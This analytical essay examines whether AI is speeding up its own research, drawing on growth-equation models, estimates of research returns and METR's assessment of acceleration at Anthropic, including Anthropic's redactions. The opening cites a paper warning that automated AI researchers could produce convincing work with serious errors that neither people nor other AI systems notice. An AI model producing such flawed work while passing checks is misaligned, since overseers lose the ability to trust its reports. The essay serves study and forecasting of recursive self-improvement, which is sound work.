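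The pessimistic view is that the remaining barriers are the ones where progress is hard to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when research tasks are vague and hard to supervise, automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The paper is about making AI safe, but the same could happen in research on better memory or planning. A laboratory might believe it had removed a barrier and discover months later that it had only improved a test score.

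However, a barrier that has no score can later get one. Before ARC-AGI-3, researchers had no standard way to measure how efficiently a model explores an unfamiliar game. Scores rose steeply within six months of ARC Prize publishing the benchmark. Some barriers that look unsuitable for automated search today may therefore lack only a good test.

Automated search will be harder for some abilities than for others. A game takes hours and has a definite end, but the benefit of continual learning might appear only after months of work. To search for continual learning the way AlphaEvolve searches for faster code, researchers would need a test that takes hours and still predicts how much a system will learn over those months.

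## Whether each crossing speeds the next

Crossing a threshold speeds the next crossing only if the improved system's gain in research ability outweighs the added difficulty of the remaining discoveries. Economists have long studied this balance in human research, and most calculations of whether AI could accelerate its own development start from one of their equations. The equation describes smooth progress without thresholds, but it shows what a crossing would have to do to shorten the time until the next one.

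### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995, and Eth and Davidson's analysis for Forethought uses the same kind of model. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a given amount of computing power can do with it, and let L be the amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ sets the overall productivity of researchers. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, for example, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β is greater than 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

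With a fixed team of people, the growth rate of A (its rate of improvement divided by A itself) is δ × L^λ × A^(−β). This falls as the software improves, because the easy ideas run out while the team stays the same size. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more labour. As Ord writes it, L = C × A, where C is the computing power that runs the automated researchers. Substituting this for L gives a growth rate of:

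δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, because each improvement then adds labour faster than it uses up easy ideas, and falls if λ is smaller than β. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β, so the threshold is r = 1. This matches the definition of r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, because software grows λ/β times as fast as effort when effort grows steadily.

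If researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1), each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 3.4 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

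Progress can be very fast for a while even when r is below 1. If r is 0.7, the first five doublings take about ten months, so software improves roughly thirtyfold within a year before slowing down. Forethought compares this very roughly with the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which comes from more and better hardware as well as better software.

When r is above 1, software improves faster and faster, but the gaps between crossings also depend on how far apart the thresholds are. Suppose r is 1.2. If AI crosses a threshold every five doublings, each gap is about 56 per cent as long as the one before. But if the first four gaps take 2, 4, 8 and 16 doublings, they last about 1.9, 2.7, 2.8 and 1.5 months, so only the fourth is shorter than the first.

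### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet observe fully automated AI research, so researchers estimate r from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of human research effort. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did this for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9.

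The estimates are highly uncertain. Tadepalli gives Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models as 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. Their estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09, so the data in that field are compatible with a loop that fizzles out. Other researchers' estimate for computer chess is lower still, at 0.83.

Much depends on what counts as research effort. By pooling four earlier estimates, Tadepalli arrives at software efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of that by the logarithm of growth in effort gives r:

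| Measure of research effort | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2.4-fold | 1.07 |
| Staff combined with spending on computing power for experiments | 3.2-fold | 0.80 |
| Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector | 1.23-fold | 4.4 |

The same record of progress can therefore imply an explosion or a fizzle. The last row probably exaggerates r, because most people in the sector do not work on the most advanced models. Choosing between the first two rows is harder, and it depends on how much past progress came from running more experiments.

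Forethought's best guess for r also spans values below and above 1. Eth and Davidson first put r at roughly 1 to 4, partly because they expect estimates based on training efficiency to miss gains from new capabilities and better prompting and harnesses. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers made past discoveries while computing power was growing quickly. Each new scale of computing may have made some discoveries easy, and a software explosion on fixed hardware would lack that help. They also note that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the limit of what a given amount of hardware can support.

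### Tenfold in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years if r stayed within Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

In the growth equation with λ at 1, the pace is proportional to A^(1 − 1/r), so software must become 10^(r/(r − 1)) times as good for the pace to rise tenfold. That is about 130 times when r is 1.9, but a million times when r is 1.2. Ho and colleagues estimated that the training efficiency of language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. At the lower end of the range for r, AI would have to make a much larger improvement than that on fixed hardware, and r would have to stay above 1 throughout.

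The time this takes also depends on how fast software is improving when the loop starts. If it is doubling every two months, the pace rises tenfold in about 16 months when r is 1.2 and in under 6 months when r is 1.9. If it is still doubling every six months, which is Forethought's estimate of the recent rate, the same rise takes nearly four years when r is 1.2 and about 16 months when r is 1.9. A quick explosion with a low r therefore requires automation itself to speed up progress greatly before the feedback has had much effect. That speed-up is a separate assumption from the value of r, but it is plausible, since a single developer could run far more automated researchers than it now employs people.

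Diminishing returns are already part of r, but other frictions that Chan and colleagues list are not. These include tasks that are hard to automate, limits on computing power for experiments, and work that simply takes time. Data is another constraint, as they expect that after 2028 the internet will not provide new data fast enough to sustain even today's pace. AI systems can generate their own training data where a program can check the answers, but progress in fields such as biology may have to wait for slow and costly feedback from the real world.

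### Capability and efficiency

The growth equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace one strong researcher. Tadepalli objects that this implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model therefore divides research into many tasks and tracks both capability, the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the output per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do.

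An explosion requires AI both to become more efficient and to learn new tasks. If it becomes more efficient but learns no new tasks, the work that only people can do limits progress. If it learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed stock of computing power has to cover more tasks, and the automated workforce never grows. Both have to improve fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both returns have to be above 1.

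The efficiency return is simply r, applied to the cost of running AI. It comes to 1.07, as in the first row of the table above. The capability return takes more steps:

1. METR's time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.
2. About 46 per cent of that growth came from better software, and the rest from more computing power.
3. Each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.
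4. Dividing the resulting growth by the growth in research effort, and adjusting for how easily one task can make up for another, gives a return of 3.45.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| Return | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
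| Both above 1 | – | – | 49% |

The 49 per cent figure is the share of simulations in which an explosion happens, given ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of simulations. At the baseline, cutting that return by just 6 per cent would prevent an explosion.

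The capability return looks comfortably high, but the evidence for it is weak. The 60 per cent in the third step comes from the distribution of METR's tasks by length, and only 15 of the tasks with measured times take people more than four hours. If Tadepalli includes all tasks over one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30 per cent of the remaining work, and the return falls to about 1.4. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real research.

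Efficiency is even more uncertain. Learning its true rate of growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth explodes, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth do. The lowest of the four estimates that Tadepalli pools counts only improvements that help as much at small scale as at large scale. These made training 2.6 times as efficient from 2012 to 2023. If they were the only gains available on fixed hardware, the efficiency return would be about 0.1 and the feedback loop would hardly start.

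### Why late crossings could matter most

Tadepalli's model has no thresholds because the share of automated tasks rises smoothly. But if AI crossed a threshold and could suddenly do a group of research tasks, that share would jump, so the model can still show how much difference such a crossing would make.

Suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks, and automated labour is so plentiful that it never runs short. People can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, and total research rises to at most this multiple of what people could do alone:

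1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

The parameter σ measures how well progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. It cannot do so at all when σ is 0, and does so more easily as σ approaches 1. With Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times the human level when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90 per cent.

Those ceilings apply only when AI labour is unlimited. The table gives the full model's results for smaller amounts of AI labour, as total research relative to people working alone.

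| AI labour relative to human labour | Half of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 210 | 960 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 130,000 |

A hundredfold increase in AI labour barely helps when AI can do only half the tasks, and automating the last tenth of the tasks barely helps when AI labour is only ten times human labour. A late crossing therefore has a dramatic effect only if AI is already cheap enough to run in very large numbers. It may well be, since Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas companies now employ thousands. The middle row is closer to that scenario than the first row is.

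The number of crossings that have already happened matters more here than their order. Suppose each of four crossings automates another 20 per cent of tasks, and AI labour is unlimited. The first raises the ceiling by a factor of 1.8, the second by 2.1, the third by 2.8 and the fourth by 5.9. If each barrier would take people 24 months, as in the earlier barrier model, the gaps would be about 24, 13.5, 6.5 and 2.3 months. The gaps shrink by a larger factor each time, even though every crossing automates the same share of tasks.

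These figures depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for AI research. Tadepalli takes his value of 0.61 from a model of the whole economy. If σ were 0, the ceilings would be 2 and 10, the same as under Amdahl's law. At 0.83, the top of his range, they would be about 59 and 760,000. Late crossings matter most at every value in between, but any estimate of the size of the effect is close to a guess.

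The model also assumes that people can move freely to whichever tasks remain. It treats AI that surpasses the best human at a task only as more efficient, so it leaves out an explosion that comes from superhuman judgement about what to research. If AI learns tasks without a clear score last, as the NeurIPS experiment suggests, automated search will be least suited to bringing about the most valuable crossings.

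### Computing power for experiments

In Tadepalli's model, computing power only runs automated researchers. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask whether more labour can make up for a shortage of it, for example through better experimental design.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, and companies respond by using 2 per cent more computing power per employee, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, each can largely replace the other, and a software explosion is possible if feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, as in the growth equation. When it is below 1, total research effort has a ceiling,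 however many automated researchers a company runs. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers could have set one off on their own.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-year observations covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They first compared computing power per employee with the ratio of wages to computing prices. Computing had become much cheaper relative to labour, and companies had bought much more of it. The comparison gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which favours an intelligence explosion.

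They then analysed the same data on the assumption that useful experiments have to be about as large as the company's leading models. The relevant quantity is then the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research computing power divided by the computing power it uses for training. If both grow a hundredfold, the company can run no more large experiments than before. Each experiment has also become more expensive relative to wages, because leading models grew faster than computing prices fell. The estimated elasticity under this assumption was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

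Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing power, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. The first estimate fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently. They describe their checks as giving similar results, but in their model a value below 1 leads to the opposite conclusion.

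Whether each crossing speeds the next depends on whether researchers need experiments at frontier scale. In a software explosion, the hardware is fixed, which limits the number of full-sized experiments researchers can run. Better algorithms don't change that number, because they make the leading model and the experiment more efficient by the same factor. But if small experiments are good enough, better algorithms let researchers learn more from the same chips. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

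A fixed ability to learn from small experiments isn't enough. If researchers can always extrapolate from a thousandth of full scale, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments, but that number doesn't keep growing as labour does. Automated researchers would have to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests, or find improvements that need little testing, possibly including better prompts and harnesses. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage was much smaller at small scale, which is discouraging for the first approach. It is also easier to predict how well a familiar design will perform when enlarged than to spot which unfamiliar design will benefit most.

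### Generation time

When r is above 1, the growth equation produces infinitely many doublings in a finite time. In an example from Forethought, the first doubling of software takes 2 months and each later one takes 75 per cent as long as the last, so all the doublings fit within 8 months. The curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote. No one working on these models seems to expect infinite progress, but some expect growth to follow the curve for a long stretch before limits intervene.

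Ord shows that even this depends on treating the feedback as continuous. Real AI systems improve in steps, since a developer has to build and train a successor before it can contribute. If each step takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date, and because each adds a finite amount, the total stays finite. Growth can therefore approach a vertical asymptote only if the generation time, the time between one system and its successor, falls towards zero.

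The time each generation takes also has to fall quickly enough for the total to stay finite. Halving it each time, as in Solomonoff's example, is enough. But if the first generation takes 4 months and the next ones take a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote. The size of each improvement hardly matters, as long as the improvements add up without limit.

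Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose a new generation arrives every three months, and successive generations are 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 times as capable as the one before. The thresholds are at every power of ten from 10 to 1,000,000 times the starting level.

| Month | Capability | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | None |
| 6 | 8 | None |
| 9 | 64 | 10 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 100 and 1,000 |
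| 15 | 32,768 | 10,000 |
| 18 | 2,097,152 | 100,000 and 1,000,000 |

Doubling capability takes three months at first and averages half a month by the end, but the gaps between crossings do not shrink smoothly. Every gap after the first is either three months or zero. If the time between model generations is fixed, acceleration eventually leads a single generation to cross several thresholds at once. Counting new models would not reveal this, because they keep arriving at the same rate, and society would have no time to adapt between simultaneous crossings.

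If the generation time falls, the gaps can shrink more evenly. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could make training three times as fast and still leave a tenfold gain for building a larger model. Ord accepts that generation times could fall a long way but thinks they are highly unlikely to approach zero, because each kind of improvement probably needs a minimum amount of time.

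He considers it plausible that an explosion would pass through several phases. If each generation improves on the last by the same factor, and each threshold is a fixed multiple of the one before, the gaps between thresholds would at first stay steady at the human pace. They would shrink as automation cut the generation time, level off when that time reached its minimum, and lengthen again as AI neared the limits of what was possible. For example, if the generation time started at 3 months and fell by 10 per cent each round to a minimum of 1 month, it would get there after eleven generations, or just under 21 months. Progress would then be extremely fast by human standards but no longer getting faster.

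A trend observed while the loop was getting shorter could not show when the shortening would end. Ord proves that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a vertical asymptote without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. He recommends that leading companies report their generation times, which would at least show whether the loop was still getting shorter.

### When self-amplification ends

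*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) combines the strength of the feedback with its delay. Its reproduction number compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes further progress. This number equals r in the growth equation. The effect of a small extra improvement grows with each development cycle if the number is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

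More researchers and computing power can speed up progress without changing that number, so fast progress doesn't prove there is a self-sustaining loop. The length of a cycle also limits how quickly the loop can amplify an improvement. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an extra improvement can at most double every six months, however much research the company does in between.

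The loop can also run through several companies. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work, and an improvement at either adds another 0.5 at the other through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither company could sustain the loop alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.2. Estimates of r from a single company's records could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

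In Burtsev's model, a self-amplifying period can also end between two thresholds. He measures capability on a scale from 0, the present level, to 1, the most that current research methods can achieve, and for illustration puts AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. In his reference case, the reproduction number is half the strength of the feedback multiplied by the distance left to 1. If the strength stays at 6, the reproduction number starts at 3, falls to 1.5 at AGI and drops below 1 two thirds of the way along the scale. Ignoring delays, progress at AGI is about 5 times as fast as at the start. It then peaks at about 6 times the starting speed and slows to 4.9 times by superintelligence.

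## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies publish many figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. Few of these measure the research speed multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with AI than without it. The table ranks five measures by how much they can show about this multiplier, using figures for Anthropic.

| Measure | Recent figure | Main weakness |
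|---|---|---|
| Acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% of the total | Nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI |
| Pace of capability scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Scores can rise faster for reasons other than AI |
| Share of research that AI leads | 26% in August 2026 | The work that people still lead may set the pace |
| Staff reports of productivity | About 12 times | People judge this badly, and one person's gain is not the company's |
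| Share of code that AI writes | Over 80% in May 2026 | Code is only part of research |

### Code and productivity

The share of code that AI writes shows how widely people use AI, but not whether they finish their work sooner. The amount of code they produce is a little more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled each researcher's total output. He assumes that lines of code are as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

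Even in a simple version of the calculation, the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose doubling a researcher's code multiplies their output by 2^a, where a reflects how much coding matters to the job. Eight times the code then multiplies output by 8^a, which is 2 if a is one third but only about 1.5 if a is one fifth. If each line does half as much as before, the useful code has only quadrupled, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6 when a is one third.

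Staff report much higher figures. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

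METR (2026) had already criticised this kind of evidence in a May review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey. It objected to the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the survey and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". People find it hard to judge their own speed. In METR's first trial with software developers, in early 2025, the developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster.

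Trials that randomly assign who may use AI should be more reliable than surveys, but they have become difficult to run. METR (2026) reported in February that its second trial was probably missing the most active users of AI. Developers who expected a lot from AI were less willing to take part or to submit tasks they might have to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

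Even if a report of a twelvefold gain is accurate, AI progress could speed up only slightly. Suppose AI makes researchers 12 times as fast at 60 per cent of their job and no faster at the rest. By Amdahl's law, the whole job goes 2.2 times as fast. If progress rises only with the square root of research effort, because people duplicate work and wait for experiments, research goes 1.5 times as fast. Part of the growth in capability also comes from computing power. If software accounts for 46 per cent of capability growth, as Tadepalli estimated for time horizons, and computing power grows no faster than before, capability improves only 1.2 times as fast.

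### The share of research that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The index is more relevant than a count of code written because it covers research as a whole, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

If AI did that 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true multiplier could be higher because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower because AI takes time to do its share and people take time to check it.

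The index is growing quickly, but its future path is very uncertain. If it gains 25 percentage points every six months, it would pass 50 per cent around February 2027 and 90 per cent near the end of that year. If instead the odds keep growing at the same rate, it would pass 50 per cent in October 2026 and 90 per cent early in 2027. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of the year. All these forecasts assume that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter was.

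### METR's study of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and the use of AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

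The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

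Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Other ways of analysing the benchmark data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later improvement look too steep. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the estimate of 1.4 may be too low.

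METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. AI's contribution alone would then raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. With the same share, that figure would be about 1.2 if the true acceleration is 1.3, and 2.6 if it is 3.

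A doubling is surprising because it seems to require far more than twice the research effort. If software accounts for 46 per cent of progress and compute has kept to its old growth rate, software must be improving about three times as fast as before for the overall pace to reach 1.9. If progress also rises only with the square root of effort, that requires nine times the research effort. A twelvefold gain in speed would be enough only if it applied to about 97 per cent of the work. Either the returns to extra effort are better than the square root implies, or some of the rise comes from something else, such as more staff, more computing power for experiments or an index that exaggerates progress.

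Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though some researchers saw early signs that this could change soon. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that conclusion and changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information.

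### What Anthropic kept private

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

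His reason is fair, but readers still have to rely on the judgement of a small team whose members disagree among themselves. METR notes that it could lose future access to AI companies if it criticises redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The difference between Anthropic's public and private statements in August is a reason to want outside checks. The company's public report described a significant speed-up, but not yet a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR used one of the private indicators to calculate an acceleration of 1.97, which is not meaningfully different from 2. The public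 statement was therefore defensible, but it suggested a slower pace than the private figures did.

Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed it, but that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Because the threshold is set by policy, a model can cross it through gradual improvement, without a sudden jump in any ability.

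### A step or a steeper slope

A year of unusually fast progress could mean that the pace has changed for good, or that one model jumped ahead and the old pace then resumed. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1 point above it.

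A single jump of this size can look like an acceleration. Suppose that Anthropic's leading models kept to the old slope from October 2025 to October 2026, except that every model from April onwards scored 5.8 points higher. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced results from that year would rise by about 22 points a year, or 1.6 times the old rate. In the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated 1.7 times the old rate.

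The two explanations differ in what should have happened after Mythos Preview. The table assumes that the old pace was 13.6 points a year and that any thresholds are evenly spaced on the index.

| | One step in April | Lasting change of slope |
|---|---|---|
| Pace after the step | 13.6 points a year | About 26 points a year |
| Gain from April to October 2026 | About 7 points | About 13 points |
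| Gaps between later crossings | As long as before | About half as long, then steady |

Unreleased models are important evidence because they cover the months after April. METR had results for three, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the earliest in July and the latest in September or October. METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because it includes newer, unreleased models. If progress had returned to the old slope after April, adding later models should have lowered the estimate, because the jump would have been spread over a longer period. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump, but thinks the internal results rule this out.

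Three models that finished training within about four months make a lasting change more likely but cannot establish one. They might include a second jump, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes scores near the top hard to interpret. If an analyst dates public models by their release and internal ones by the end of training, and release usually comes two months after training ends, the internal models will appear about 2.3 points further ahead than they should.

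The jump at Mythos Preview may not have come from crossing a threshold either. Its price was about five times as high, which Todd takes as some evidence that the model was about five times as large. He also suggests that Anthropic had been behind other developers on the ECI and may have caught up. The ordinary score of Opus 4.7 is consistent with size explaining much of the jump. METR's finding about training compute is evidence against size as an explanation for the whole year, but one unusually large model could still explain a jump within it.

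Catching up would also help explain why Anthropic's pace could double while the public ECI record rose at a steady rate up to Claude Fable 5. The public record also leaves out unreleased models, so an acceleration inside a company may not appear there for months.

If there was only one step, it is possible evidence of a threshold, but not that crossing one threshold speeds up the next crossing. If the slope changed, AI is reaching new levels of capability faster, without necessarily crossing any threshold. The gaps between crossings don't keep shrinking in either case, since AI improving by a steady 26 points a year would cross evenly spaced thresholds at regular intervals. A slope that keeps getting steeper would suggest that the gaps are shrinking. METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions evidence that some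 growth rates have recently risen further. METR lists this among the reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration, along with reasons it might have overestimated it, such as an unusually slow pace from 2023 to 2025.

### Evidence that the loop is still weak

AI can double the pace of research without starting a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Two of the researchers summarised the work in METR's *Notes*, where no later entry had revised that conclusion as of 16 November. Ramez Naam has estimated that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion.

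In the growth equation, a large speed-up can coexist with weak feedback because, before full automation, only part of the research effort grows as AI improves. If doubling AI labour multiplies total research effort by 2^s, where s is between 0 and 1, progress accelerates only if s × r is above 1. This requires s to be above 0.53 if r is 1.9, and above 0.83 if r is 1.2.

In these terms, Naam's estimate would put s × r between 0.1 and 0.2. A company in that position could still double its pace by giving every researcher a much better assistant, but the pace would not keep rising by itself.

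Naam has since used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research. He uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not released anything comparable. His evidence and METR's can both be right because they concern different companies and different kinds of work. METR says it is unsure how far the acceleration on well-specified tasks extends to broader ones.

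An earlier METR study, from March 2026, found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a popular coding benchmark. A benchmark that overstates AI's ability to do real work does not necessarily overstate how fast that ability is improving, because the share of changes that pass the tests and the share that maintainers would accept could both double in the same period.

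### What researchers expect

METR's result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Forecasters who expected so little speedup have good reason to expect faster progress than they did before, but METR's range still includes 1.3.

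The forecasts vary by several years. In February 2026, before most of these data existed, Thomas Kwa predicted that AI would automate 99 per cent of AI research in about 2032. He used a simple model adapted from one by the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's index puts nearly full automation in 2027. OpenAI aims to have an AI system that can make further progress on AI research by March 2028, though a company's target is not a neutral forecast.

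Whether people think AI progress is ahead of or behind the schedule in *AI 2027* depends heavily on which measure they trust. thezvi considers METR's result several months ahead of the scenario. Naam found that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete at 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted.

Researchers disagree about what happens after AI can do their jobs. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from assisting researchers to developing AI by itself, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at companies. The company researchers may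 know more about unreleased systems, but they have also chosen to work where people expect rapid progress. The interviews predate the acceleration that METR measured.

### Telling shrinking gaps from a single speed-up

METR compared the pace before and after October 2025. Two periods can show that progress got faster, but a third is needed to show whether it is still getting faster. If the pace is now 26 AECI points a year and stays there, Anthropic's best model will gain about 13 points in the next six months and 26 in a year. If the pace instead keeps growing by a factor of 1.9 a year, the gains will be about 15 and 36 points. The 2-point difference after six months would be too small to detect, because Epoch's interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about 3 points in each direction. The 10-point difference after a year should be clear, unless the benchmarks have become too easy by then.

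Other observations would help to show whether AI was responsible.

| Observation | After a single speed-up | If the gaps keep shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Research speed multiplier | Rises, then levels off | Rises with each new generation of AI |
| Generation time | Falls, then levels off | Keeps falling, or each successor improves by more |
| Research without an automatic score | People still make the main decisions | AI completes more of it without help |
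| Failed attempts before each advance | Increase as fast as research speeds up | Increase more slowly than research speeds up |

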